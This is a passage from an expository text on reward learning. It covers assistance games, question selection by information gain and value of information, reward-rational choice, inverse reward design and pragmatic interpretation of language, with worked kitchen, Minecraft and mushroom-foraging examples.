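A real person might not think of waiting. In a small pilot by Malik and colleagues, 12 people cooked with both kinds of robot, knowing which one was programmed to expect teaching. The CIRL robot did significantly better with five recipes, but there was little difference with two to four, and its overall advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Ten of the twelve people preferred the CIRL robot. Several said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one had picked ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". These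 results are encouraging for CIRL, though ten of the participants had technical backgrounds and each task lasted only two moves.

Six recipes is also a small number of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved a far larger assistance game, in which a robot helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the person has in mind. Their system trains a neural network to predict rewards and the person's next actions, then searches ahead using those predictions. A simulated builder working alone completed 71 per cent of the house in 200 actions. With the assistant, the pair completed 80 per cent and the builder took only 158 actions. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. If it built the walls too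 high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

This largely answers the complaint that assistance games take too much computation to be useful, but Laidlaw and colleagues gave up a feature of the 2016 game, in which the person works out how best to teach the particular robot. They instead fixed a model of the human player, based on imitation, and trained the assistant to respond to it as well as possible. The modelled player's actions depend on the goal and the state of the building, not on what the assistant believes, so any teaching must already be in the behaviour that the model imitates.

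### Two players who have not agreed on a code

The optimal pair of policies is the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the person sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say such coordination is infeasible in practice because nobody can program the person, and they leave the problem to later work.

Suppose a person wants a robot to serve either coffee or tea, and can take a blue cup or a white one without caring which. If they agree that blue means coffee and white means tea, the robot will always serve the right drink. The opposite code would work just as well, but if the person uses one code and the robot the other, the robot will serve the wrong drink every time. If the person instead picks cups at random and the robot ignores the choice, the robot's expected regret is 0.50, yet neither can do better by changing their behaviour alone.

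Hadfield-Menell calls a pair of policies a *pedagogic equilibrium* when each is the best response to the other, and proves with a similar construction that such a pair need not be the best one available. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said the equilibria of these games should be treated carefully and described a trade-off between information and robustness. A purely symbolic code can convey almost anything, but a small mismatch can make the robot do the opposite of what the person wants. Imitation conveys less, but it relies only on people doing roughly what they want, which limits how badly it can go wrong.

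One way out is to start from behaviour that both players can predict without any agreement. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will add one more each. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose that they want the wide shape, but the robot's initial belief in it is only 0.20. The person puts a block at the side. Someone working alone would certainly do this for the wide shape and would do it half the time for the tall one, so an IRL robot's new belief in the wide shape is

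(0.20 × 1) / (0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.33

The robot still thinks the tall shape more likely and puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape and finishes it. Whenever the initial belief is below one third, the person has no move that gets them the wide shape, and assuming they are more rational does not help.

A robot that expects teaching reasons one step further. Someone who wanted the tall shape would have removed any doubt by starting on top, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. Both players can reach this convention on their own by starting from how a person would build alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever every goal gets a distinct signal and signalling loses no reward. Their method is fast because its running time grows only in proportion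 to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ|. These conditions are demanding, and the paperclips game fails the second because the signal at θ = 0.49 loses 0.02 of reward.

Players can also develop a convention through practice. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game that repeats for T rounds, in which θ may change every round. Unlike the robot in CIRL, their assistant sees the reward after each round. They give separate learning algorithms for the person and the assistant. Their benchmark is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The pair's total reward falls short of this by an amount that grows at most roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely believed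 conjecture in complexity theory is false.

These are the first algorithms for repeated assistance games with a proof of both efficiency and performance, and they need no central planner. But the person has to follow one of the algorithms and repeatedly solve an optimisation problem over joint policies. The result shows that two cooperative learners can find a good code for communicating without agreeing on it beforehand, but it does not cover people who act out of habit, such as someone pressing buttons on a drinks machine.

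### Words and questions in the game

In the 2016 navigation experiment, the person teaches only by moving, and the robot does nothing during the learning phase. The definition also allows the person's actions, Aᴴ, to include sentences and the robot's actions, Aᴿ, to include questions. Because the two share a reward, a question that interrupts the person's breakfast lowers the reward equally for both, so a robot following an optimal policy would ask only when the answer was worth the interruption.

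As in standard IRL, adding sentences to the list of actions does not give the robot their meanings. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that if the person has a keyboard, one equilibrium is for them to type out their reward function and let the robot do everything else. Hadfield-Menell agreed, but classed this with the informative and brittle codes. Mathematically, "I like coffee" could signal a preference for tea if both players used it that way. Much of this freedom disappears once the robot has a model of how people use English. In principle, solving the game also determines which questions the robot should ask and when, but each possible question multiplies the futures that the planner must consider, so a working robot usually needs a simpler rule for choosing one.

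## How does an AI choose which question to ask?

Working systems usually score each candidate question, ask the highest-scoring one, update the belief with the answer, and repeat, instead of solving the whole game. This method is *myopic* because the score doesn't account for later questions. How well it works depends on which questions the robot can ask and what the score measures.

### What people find natural to ask and answer

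A *query* is any question the agent asks the person, in words or as a choice between behaviours. The agent can ask what the person would do in some situation and treat the answer as another observed action. It can show two behaviours and ask which is better. It can also ask about a feature directly, for example whether it matters how close a cup passes to a laptop. Some systems ask designers to compare whole reward functions.

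Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, began by studying what people ask when they are learning. Twelve participants watched two recorded demonstrations of each of four abstract tasks, such as stacking coloured circles by a rule modelled on making a sandwich. They could question the experimenter before and while doing each task themselves, and asked about 41 questions each. Of these, 82 per cent were *feature queries*, such as "Does the way in which I grasp this matter?" Another 14 per cent were *label queries*, which ask whether an action was right, and only 4 per cent were requests for a demonstration. Most questions needed only a yes or no. Participants also often used their hands, for instance holding up a green circle while asking whether the top one had to be green.

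In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink, and the robot asked them questions.

| Query | Example | Time to ask | Time to answer | People who called it the smartest | People who called it the easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 | 10 |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 | 3 |
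| Feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 | 5 |

Participants clearly judged feature queries the smartest, but the differences in ease were not statistically significant. The comparison is also rough, because the experimenters wrote the questions in advance and tied each kind to a single task. Some people did not understand the feature queries at first, and without those cases the average answer took 4.1 seconds. A plain yes can also mislead the robot. One participant answered yes but then noted on the questionnaire that the method would work only with a full box of cereal.

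Cakmak and Thomaz recommend relying mainly on feature queries, but warn that these are the hardest kind for a robot to put in a form people understand. A robot can replay any motion and ask whether it was right, but a question about a feature only works if the person can recognise that feature. The robot can often show what it means, for example by tilting a bottle, which is easier to follow than a question about the orientation of its hand around the x-axis.

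### Counting bits

*Information gain* measures how much an answer is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about the reward function. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ P(R) log₂ P(R)

where the sum runs over the candidate reward functions. Suppose the kitchen robot considers four of them equally likely: the person's favourite drink is black coffee, white coffee, black tea or white tea. Its uncertainty is then 2 bits. The information gain of a question is

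IG = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

"Coffee or tea?" leaves two possibilities whatever the answer, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the gain is 1 bit. "Is black coffee your favourite?" splits the possibilities one and three. A yes, with probability 0.25, settles the matter, and a no leaves three possibilities, or 1.585 bits:

IG = 2 − (0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1.585) = 0.81

Now suppose the robot asks whether the person wants their drink at 80 degrees or 80.1. The person can't tell the difference and answers at random. All four possibilities remain equally likely, so the gain is zero.

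The same quantity can be written in another way, which makes it clearer why the temperature question fails:

IG = H(answer) − E_R[ H(answer | R) ]

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's uncertainty in answering, averaged over the reward functions they might have. For the temperature question, both terms are 1 bit, so they cancel. For "Coffee or tea?", the second term is zero if the person always answers correctly. If they are Boltzmann-rational with α = 1, they name the drink they prefer only 73 per cent of the time, and the gain falls to 0.16 bits. At α = 5, the gain is 0.94 bits. A robot therefore needs some idea of how reliably the person answers before it can tell which questions are informative.

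### When the answer changes nothing

Suppose the kitchen has run out of milk. "Do you take milk?" still splits the four possibilities two and two and still yields 1 bit, but the robot will serve the same drink whatever the person says. *Value of information* leaves such questions out, because it measures how much an answer is expected to improve what the agent then does:

VOI = Σ P(answer) × V(after that answer) − V(now)

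V is the expected reward of the best action under a given belief. Suppose the right choice between coffee and tea is worth 1 and the wrong choice 0. Without asking, the robot has an expected reward of 0.50. If the answer is "black coffee", the expected reward rises to 1. If the answer is "not black coffee", the robot serves tea, which is right two times in three. The expected reward with the question is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.75, an improvement of 0.25.

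| Question | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee or tea? | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| Is black coffee your favourite? | 0.81 bits | 0.25 |
| Do you take milk? (there is none) | 1 bit | 0 |
| 80 degrees or 80.1? | 0 bits | 0 |

The value of a question depends on the decisions the robot will face. With the original drinks machine, asking whether the person wanted coffee or just liked pressing the left button was pointless, because the robot would press the left button either way. After someone swapped the buttons, the answer was worth 0.50 per cup. A robot that does not know what it will have to do later therefore has some reason to gather information that is useless now.

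The first active-learning algorithm for IRL, from *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009), used a rule somewhere between these two measures. The agent picks the state in which the candidate reward functions differ most on the right action, and asks what the person would do there. This leaves out differences between reward functions that would never affect behaviour, but it also ignores how bad a wrong action would be.

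In the simplest test, the agent had to find the peak of a reward function on a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1. The true peak was at 0.15. A demonstration at the two ends of the line showed only that the peak was between them. The algorithm then asked which way to move at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, closing in from both sides. On a 15-by-15 grid with one goal square, it needed about a third as many answers as random questioning to reach the same error. It had no clear advantage on a 10-by-10 grid where each square had its own unrelated reward, because an answer about one square was no evidence about the others.

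Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, used the same kind of question but chose it by value of information. This is feasible because, by Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, the best policy after each possible answer is the best policy for the average reward function. Cohn, Durfee and Singh compared the two rules on a 21-by-21 grid with 2,500 possible reward functions, using programs in place of a person.

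The results depended on how much weight the robot gave to future rewards. With γ = 0.2, only the squares near its starting point mattered much. The value rule led to questions about those squares, while Lopes and colleagues' rule did about as well as asking at random. With γ = 0.99, their rule had overtaken the value rule by the fourth question. With γ = 0.999, the value rule was ahead again because its questions concentrated on the goal area, where the robot would spend most of its time.

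The value rule is also slow, because it has to work out a new policy for every possible answer. In a simulated driving task, it took about 200 times as long as Lopes and colleagues' rule to assess each question. Their rule found better questions when there were less than three seconds to choose, but the value rule did better with more time. For choosing a single question, a combination of the two matched or beat both at every time limit. It used Lopes and colleagues' rule to rank 16 random candidates, then the value rule to assess as many of the top ones as time allowed.

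Picking the most valuable next question can miss the most valuable series of questions, which may be why the value rule fell behind at γ = 0.99. Suppose that milk is available again and that the robot earns 1 for serving exactly the right drink out of the four and 0 for any other. It can also serve water, which earns 0.60 with everybody. If it asks "Coffee or tea?", it still has only an even chance of getting the milk right, so it will serve water whatever the answer, and the question has a value of zero. The same is true of "Do you take milk?" The two answers together would raise the reward from 0.60 to 1, but a robot that asks only questions with a positive value will ask neither and will always serve water. Each question has an information gain of 1 bit, so a robot that chooses questions by information gain would ask both.

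Neither measure is best in every case. Many later systems have used information gain or something like it, partly because it takes much less computation. But *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites recent work that shows rules based on uncertainty about the reward's parameters can lead to poor questions, and proposes a rule based on regret instead.

### Questions nobody can answer

Asking people what they would do is of little use when they can't do the task well. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, cite moving a robot arm with many joints and performing an aggressive driving manoeuvre as examples. Their system instead shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better. It generates the trajectories itself, within the limits of what the car or robot can physically do. In simulated driving, it learned the reward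 function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate their own trajectories.

A choice between two options yields at most 1 bit of information, so identifying one of 1,000 equally likely reward functions takes at least ten comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) therefore starts with demonstrations, which give the robot a rough idea of the reward, and then uses comparisons to refine it.

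Sadigh and colleagues chose each comparison by *volume removal*, which aims to eliminate as much of the space of possible reward functions as it can. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a serious flaw in this rule. In effect, its score is

1 − Σ P(answer)²

where P(answer) is the robot's own prediction of what the person will say. The score is highest when the robot considers all answers equally likely, and the reason for its uncertainty makes no difference. "Coffee or tea?" scores 0.50. So does "80 degrees or 80.1?", while the useful question about black coffee scores only 0.375. The answer about temperature does remove half of the volume, but it removes half of every candidate's probability. Once the robot rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, its belief is back where it started.

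Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the person the same trajectory twice achieves the maximum score under volume removal. The method had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually got stuck on another, more informative one. Volume removal can also choose options that differ but are too similar for the person to tell apart. If a household robot thinks that the right speed for reaching towards a plate could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

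Their remedy is information gain, which scores a question by subtracting the person's uncertainty about the answer from the robot's, so the repeated trajectory scores zero. It needs no separate term for how easy a question is, and it takes about as much computation as volume removal. It also limits the harm from choosing one question at a time. For any small number ε, a robot that chooses this way collects at least 1 − ε of the information in the best possible series if it may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. To be sure of 90 per cent, it needs about 2.3 times as many. The proof assumes a finite list of possible questions and ignores sampling errors.

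The robot also has to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and subtract this from its information gain. They prove that the robot should stop if and only if the result is negative for every available question. This works because, on average, an answer never yields more bits later than it would now. Value of information lacks this property, as the example of the robot that serves water shows. The drawback is that the penalty has to be in bits, and it is hard to say how many bits a minute of a person's time at breakfast is worth. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set the penalty using trial runs with 100 simulated users, and the robot then stopped close to the best moment. Value of information is easier to use in this respect, because the harm of an interruption and the benefit of a better drink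 are both amounts of reward.

They compared the two rules in four simulated settings, including driving, tossing an object into a basket and reaching between obstacles with a robot arm. In tests with 100 random reward functions, the robot learned faster with information gain in all four settings. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers under that rule, especially to the early questions. Adding an "About Equal" option reduced wrong answers further under both rules, and in three of the settings the robot also learned something useful from that reply.

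Fifteen people then answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person saw 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In driving and tossing, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from those questions (p < 0.05). This is good evidence that easier questions lead to better learning, but the groups were small. The participants had also ranked the features by importance beforehand, which probably made their answers more consistent.

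The method still depends on an accurate model of the person. If the robot overestimates how well people can judge speed, it will go back to asking about 4.9 and 5.1. Bıyık and colleagues name this dependence as the main limitation and suggest learning the model separately for each user.

### Which kind of question, and can the person answer it?

These methods fix the kind of query in advance and choose only its content. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) describes INQUIRE, a system that chooses both. It can ask for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or a verdict of good or bad. To compare these queries, it treats every reply as a choice from a set. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown, and a verdict is a choice between two labels. The system can then compute each query's information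 gain and ask the one with the highest.

In four simulated tasks, INQUIRE learned more accurate reward functions than two methods that used a single kind of query or a fixed sequence of kinds. Its advantage was greatest when the robot had to ask again in a situation where it had already received feedback. INQUIRE can also take the person's effort into account, which may considerably change which query it chooses. In Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment, requesting and receiving a demonstration took about 31 seconds, compared with 17 for a label query, so a demonstration would need to yield about 1.8 times as much information to be worth the time.

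A system can use a language model, instead of a formula, to predict which questions a person will find hard. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) does this for a route planner. The user describes the drive they want, such as a safe and scenic one with no hurry, and a language model turns the description into weights on ten concepts, including speed, safety and scenery. The planner then shows pairs of routes and asks which is better. The user can explain their choice, and can also say that a question was too hard. Before each question, the planner ranks the possible pairs by uncertainty. The language model then checks the top pairs in order, using the user's earlier remarks about difficulty, until it finds one that it predicts the user can compare.

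Simulated users could answer about 64 per cent of all route comparisons, but only 43 per cent of those the planner asked without the filter. Bıyık and colleagues had identified this problem. MAPLE's uncertainty score, as the paper defines it, is highest when the user is equally likely to pick either route, so it favours hard questions. The filter raised the answerable share to 58 per cent and made learning noticeably faster. An information-gain score would have discounted many of the hard questions before the language model saw them.

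The benefit depends on how well the language model judges difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the five models tested, accepted 72 per cent of the answerable route questions and wrongly accepted 38 per cent of the others. If the list is long enough, the share of accepted questions that the user can answer should be

(0.43 × 0.72) / (0.43 × 0.72 + 0.57 × 0.38) = 0.59

which is almost exactly what Mahmud and colleagues observed. A much smaller model, Mistral 7B, accepted 65 per cent of the answerable questions and 70 per cent of the unanswerable ones, so using it as a filter would have made matters worse. These were 2024 models, and current ones would probably do better. In a second test, with a simulated household robot, users could answer only about a fifth of the top-ranked questions. The filter added just two or three answers over 30 questions, and the robot learned only slightly better.

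The users were all simulated. The simulation counted a question as unanswerable when the two routes were too similar on the concepts that mattered most to the user. A real driver might struggle to answer for other reasons, such as not knowing the roads.

MAPLE gained more from the user's descriptions and explanations than from its choice of questions. Mahmud and colleagues tested this by turning the filter off and picking questions at random. In the household task, after five answers, a method that used only comparisons predicted 82 per cent of the user's preferences correctly. MAPLE predicted 92 per cent with Mistral 7B, which had been useless as a filter. With GPT-4o mini it predicted 83 per cent, and the robot behaved worse than with comparisons alone because the model had badly misread some of the instructions. In both tasks, the relative weights of the concepts came mostly from what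 the user said, and further comparisons changed them little.

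## How can an explanation in words become evidence about a reward function?

MAPLE's language model turned each driver's remarks directly into weights. This often worked well, but the method doesn't model why a person says one thing rather than another, and a robot needs such a model before it can treat a sentence as Bayesian evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a single model for nearly everything a person might say or do, in which the person chooses from a set of options and usually picks one that leads the robot to behave well.

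### One formula for paths, pushes and sentences

The method needs two ingredients. One is the set of options that were open to the person. The other is a *grounding*, written ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability that the person picks option c is then

P(c | R) = exp(α R(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ exp(α R(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options, and R(ψ(c)) is an average if the option fits several behaviours. This is the Boltzmann formula again, except that an option gets its reward from the behaviour it calls for. A robot therefore no longer needs to know what reward a person gets from uttering a sentence.

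Suppose the kitchen robot has to bring a cup to the table. It can cross the rug or go round it, and going round takes longer, which lowers the reward by 0.5. Either the person minds it crossing the rug, in which case crossing lowers the reward by 2, or they don't mind at all. The robot starts out treating these two possibilities as equally likely, and α = 1.

| What the person does | What they could have done instead | Behaviour it stands for | New belief that they mind |
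|---|---|---|---|
| Walks round the rug | Walk across it | The path they took | 0.68 |
| Pushes the robot aside as it heads for the rug | Let it carry on | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position | 0.68 |
| Says "Keep off the rug" | Say "Come to the table" | Any path that fits the words, all equally likely | 0.61 |

In the demonstration, someone who minds walks round with probability e^(−0.5) / (e^(−0.5) + e^(−2)) = 0.82, and someone who doesn't mind does so with probability e^(−0.5) / (e^(−0.5) + 1) = 0.38. The push leads to the same two behaviours, so it provides the same evidence if pushing takes no effort. The sentence is weaker evidence because "Come to the table" would have kept the robot off the rug half the time anyway. If the alternative had been "Cross the rug", the sentence would have been as strong as the demonstration. The result therefore depends on the alternatives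 the robot has to imagine, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong list can lead to worse inferences.

The alternatives also help the robot understand what people mean. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted that would have said "Stay there". The formula takes this into account because "Stay there" is among the options. Linguists call this kind of reasoning *pragmatic*.

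A robot can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplication, provided that each choice depends only on the reward function. If it sees the person walk round the rug and also hears "Keep off the rug", it reaches a belief of 0.77. The kind of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, points out that if someone hit the off switch when they could have corrected the robot by hand or in words, they probably thought the robot was about to do something disastrous. Milli also notes that a robot in an assistance game still needs a model of how the person's actions depend on the reward function, and this formula can supply one.

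### When the explanation is a reward function

A designer who writes a reward function is also explaining what they want, in a very exact language. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats that explanation as the definition of success. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence. They assume that the designer had certain surroundings in mind, and chose a reward function that makes the robot behave well there. If R̃ is the stated reward function and R the true one,

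P(R̃ | R) ∝ exp( α × E[ R(τ) ] )

where τ is the path of a robot that pursues R̃ in those surroundings. Bayes' rule then gives a belief about R.

Suppose a designer writes "1 point for pressing the left button" while testing the robot on the old drinks machine, where the left button makes coffee. A reward of 1 for getting coffee would have produced the same behaviour on that machine. A robot using inverse reward design therefore treats the two rewards as equally likely (if it had no prior reason to favour either), even though the designer wrote down only one. If someone later swaps the coffee and tea buttons, this robot is uncertain which one to press, whereas a robot that took the written reward literally would confidently press the left one and serve tea.

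The method is cautious, but it discards whatever the designer's choice of terms might have revealed, because it considers only the behaviour that a reward function produces. A designer who had written "1 point for coffee" would have left the robot just as uncertain. In one of the approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the robot works out how it would behave under the stated reward, then runs IRL as if it had seen a number of demonstrations of that behaviour. This approximation therefore has the same ambiguity as IRL.

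The main test of inverse reward design was a grid world with dirt, grass and a target. The designer wanted the robot to reach the target quickly and keep off the grass, and tested it on training maps that were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The new maps were also 5 per cent lava, which the designer had forgotten about. A robot that took the designer's reward function literally often drove through the lava. The robot using inverse reward design treated the weight on lava as uncertain, because any weight would have produced the same behaviour in training, and it mostly avoided the lava.

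Uncertainty about lava's reward would not have been enough to keep the robot off it. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot that maximises expected reward acts on the average of its candidate reward functions. If lava might be worth anything from −10 to +10, the average is 0, and the robot drives over it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot assume the worst candidate at every step. This protects it from lava, but would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

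The robot also did well in a harder version, where it had no label for lava and saw only 50 raw measurements per square. It did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier trained on the three familiar terrains. The candidate reward functions were weighted sums of the raw measurements, but the behaviour now depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of those measurements. This made it harder to find weights that fitted the behaviour and to judge how uncertain to be about them. All of these designers were simulated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the real remedy for bad reward functions would be to use the robot's uncertainty to ask the designer further questions.

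*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) works out how to ask a designer questions about the reward function. In its example, Alice is designing a flight-shopping assistant. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She puts weights on price and stops, sees the assistant choose the best available flight, a $7 non-stop daytime one, and considers the job done. She never notices that she left out overnight flights. Inverse reward design can't help much, because it learns only that the $7 flight was the best.

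In the active version, the assistant shows Alice two reward functions and asks which she would rather use. Neither gives any weight to stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice would not have bought either, but she prefers the $8 flight because it costs only $2 more and she would pay $3 to sleep at home. The assistant learns from her answer that overnight flights matter to her. Comparing poor options reveals preferences that she would not reveal by naming only the best option. With n candidate reward functions, asking for the best one has at most n possible answers, whereas enough pairwise comparisons can rank all n.

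Mindermann and colleagues chose each question by information gain and tested the method on simulated flight shopping and navigation, with 20 features in each. After as few as five answers, small questions picked at random led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and questions chosen by information gain reduced regret further. In a variant, the designer set the weight of one feature while the algorithm fixed the others. Answers about simple weighted sums were enough to learn a true reward function with hundreds of interactions between features, as long as the algorithm's model included such interactions. When the model was limited to a simple sum, its estimates had very little uncertainty but led to high regret.

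These results are good, but the test was easy because the simulated designers made mistakes at exactly the rate the algorithm assumed. The questions also can't reveal anything about a feature that is missing from the training environment, so the robot still can't learn about lava, although Alice's assistant can learn about overnight flights. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) also makes the designer's job easier, by letting the designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments. The robot treats all of these functions as evidence about one true reward.

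### What a mushroom guide should say

Far more people can talk than can write a reward function. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) extend inverse reward design to speech. They assume that a helpful speaker chooses words based on what the listener will do in response, much as a designer chooses a reward function for the behavior it will produce. Unlike the designer, the speaker can also talk about things that aren't present yet.

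One example is mushroom foraging. There are nine kinds of mushroom, from three colours and three textures, and the reward for picking one is the sum of its colour and texture values. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2. Spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. Each patch contains three different kinds, so there are 84 possible patches. The tourist picks one mushroom from a patch, advised by a guide who knows the values when the tourist doesn't.

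The guide can give an instruction, such as "Take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "Green is +2". Given an instruction, a *literal listener* takes the specified mushroom if it is present and otherwise picks at random. Given a description, the listener believes the stated value, treats every other feature as worth 0 on average, and chooses Boltzmann-rationally with α = 3.

If the tourist will visit H patches in total, and the guide can see only the first, the value of a sentence is

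U = (1/H) × (reward in this patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (average reward in a later patch)

H is the guide's *horizon*. Suppose the visible patch has a spotted red, a solid blue and a striped blue mushroom, worth 1, −2 and −3. "Take the spotted red one" earns 1 here. A later patch has a one in three chance of containing a spotted red mushroom. If it doesn't, the tourist picks at random from the other kinds, which are worth −0.125 on average. The average reward in a later patch is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−0.125) = 0.25. The same kind of calculation gives the rest of the table.

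| Sentence | Reward in this patch | Average reward in a later patch | Value at H = 1 | Value at H = 4 | Value at H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| "Green is +2" | −1.33 | 1.28 | −1.33 | 0.62 | 1.02 |

A guide who can say only these sentences should give the instruction if the tourist will visit one patch, warn about blue for two to eight patches, and talk about green for nine or more, even though no green mushroom is visible. The simulated guides in *How to talk so AI will learn* also moved from spotted red to blue to green as the number of patches grew. Instructions suit an agent that someone supervises closely, while an agent that will act on its own benefits more from descriptions. Instructions also become more useful relative to descriptions when there are more mushrooms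 to choose from, because one description may not be enough to identify the best one.

### Working out why the guide said it

A literal listener learns very little from an instruction. A *pragmatic listener* asks which values would have led a guide to give it. Take a patch with one spotted red and one solid red mushroom, and suppose the only open question is whether spots are worth +1, 0 or −1, with each equally likely. The guide is thinking only of this patch and chooses between two instructions, with α = 3. The probability of "Take the spotted red one" is

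spots worth +1: e³ / (e³ + 1) = 0.95

spots worth 0: 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50

spots worth −1: e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + 1) = 0.05

These add up to 1.50, so after hearing the instruction the listener's beliefs are 0.95/1.50 = 0.64, 0.50/1.50 = 0.33 and 0.05/1.50 = 0.03. The listener now expects spots to be worth 0.60 on average. In a later patch with a spotted green and a solid green mushroom, the literal listener has no basis for choosing, but the pragmatic listener takes the spotted one because it has used the instruction as evidence about the reward function.

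How far the listener should generalise depends on the guide's horizon. A guide with ten patches in mind would probably have mentioned green if it were valuable, so silence about green is evidence that it is not. That inference fails if the guide was thinking only of this patch. The listener can infer the horizon along with the values, because the horizon affects which type of sentence the guide chooses. Given the true values and the three sentences in the table, a guide gives the instruction with probability 0.51 at H = 1 and 0.06 at H = 10. A listener who initially thought these two horizons equally likely would, after hearing the instruction, assign probability 0.89 to H = 1.

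To test this on people, the same team recruited 119 participants to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed the checks. Each participant advised 28 tourists, who were visiting one, two or four patches, by choosing one sentence per tourist from nine instructions and sixteen descriptions, which gave 2,772 sentences in total. As the theory predicts, participants preferred instructions for a single patch and descriptions for longer trips. The team then gave each sentence to several simulated listeners and calculated how much each listener would earn in later patches. Picking at random earns 0 on average, and always picking the best mushroom earns 1.75. The team also had each listener keep learning from its own experience over 25 choices.

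| Listener | Average reward in later patches | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hears nothing | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the number of patches | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number of patches | 0.94 | 9.55 |

With one sentence from a menu, the best listener gets just over half of the possible reward. The sentence also cuts regret when learning by experience by about a fifth. Surprisingly, inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it. According to the team, people do not follow the theory exactly, so a listener that allows for this does better.

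*How to talk so AI will learn* reports that, compared with a literal interpretation, pragmatic reasoning raised the reward from the average instruction by 0.42 but lowered the reward from the average description by 0.07. Descriptions did worse because the pragmatic listener assumes a guide who cares only about what the tourist will do and is therefore willing to exaggerate. For example, telling a literal listener that spots are worth +2 yields a reward of 0.64 in later patches, against 0.56 for the truth. A listener who expects such exaggeration does not quite believe an honest guide, and the participants were almost always honest. Adding a preference for the truth to the model of the guide would probably fix this.

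Obeying instructions literally is also a problem, because 57 per cent of the instructions named something other than the best kind of mushroom, the spotted green. A literal listener told to take solid green mushrooms must keep taking them even after learning from experience that spotted green ones are better.

The evidence for pragmatic listening is strong in this simple setting, where everyone agrees on what the words mean and the guide speaks only once. But a wrong model of the speaker can make pragmatic listening worse than literal listening, as happened in simulations by Sumers and colleagues when the listener wrongly assumed the speaker had a long horizon.

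### "Because of its colour"

People often explain a choice as they make it, and the reason can be more informative than the choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) show people two mushrooms and ask which is better, as in ordinary preference learning. They then ask which mushroom is better on each feature, and which features mattered to the choice. The researchers treat any feature the person does not mention as irrelevant.

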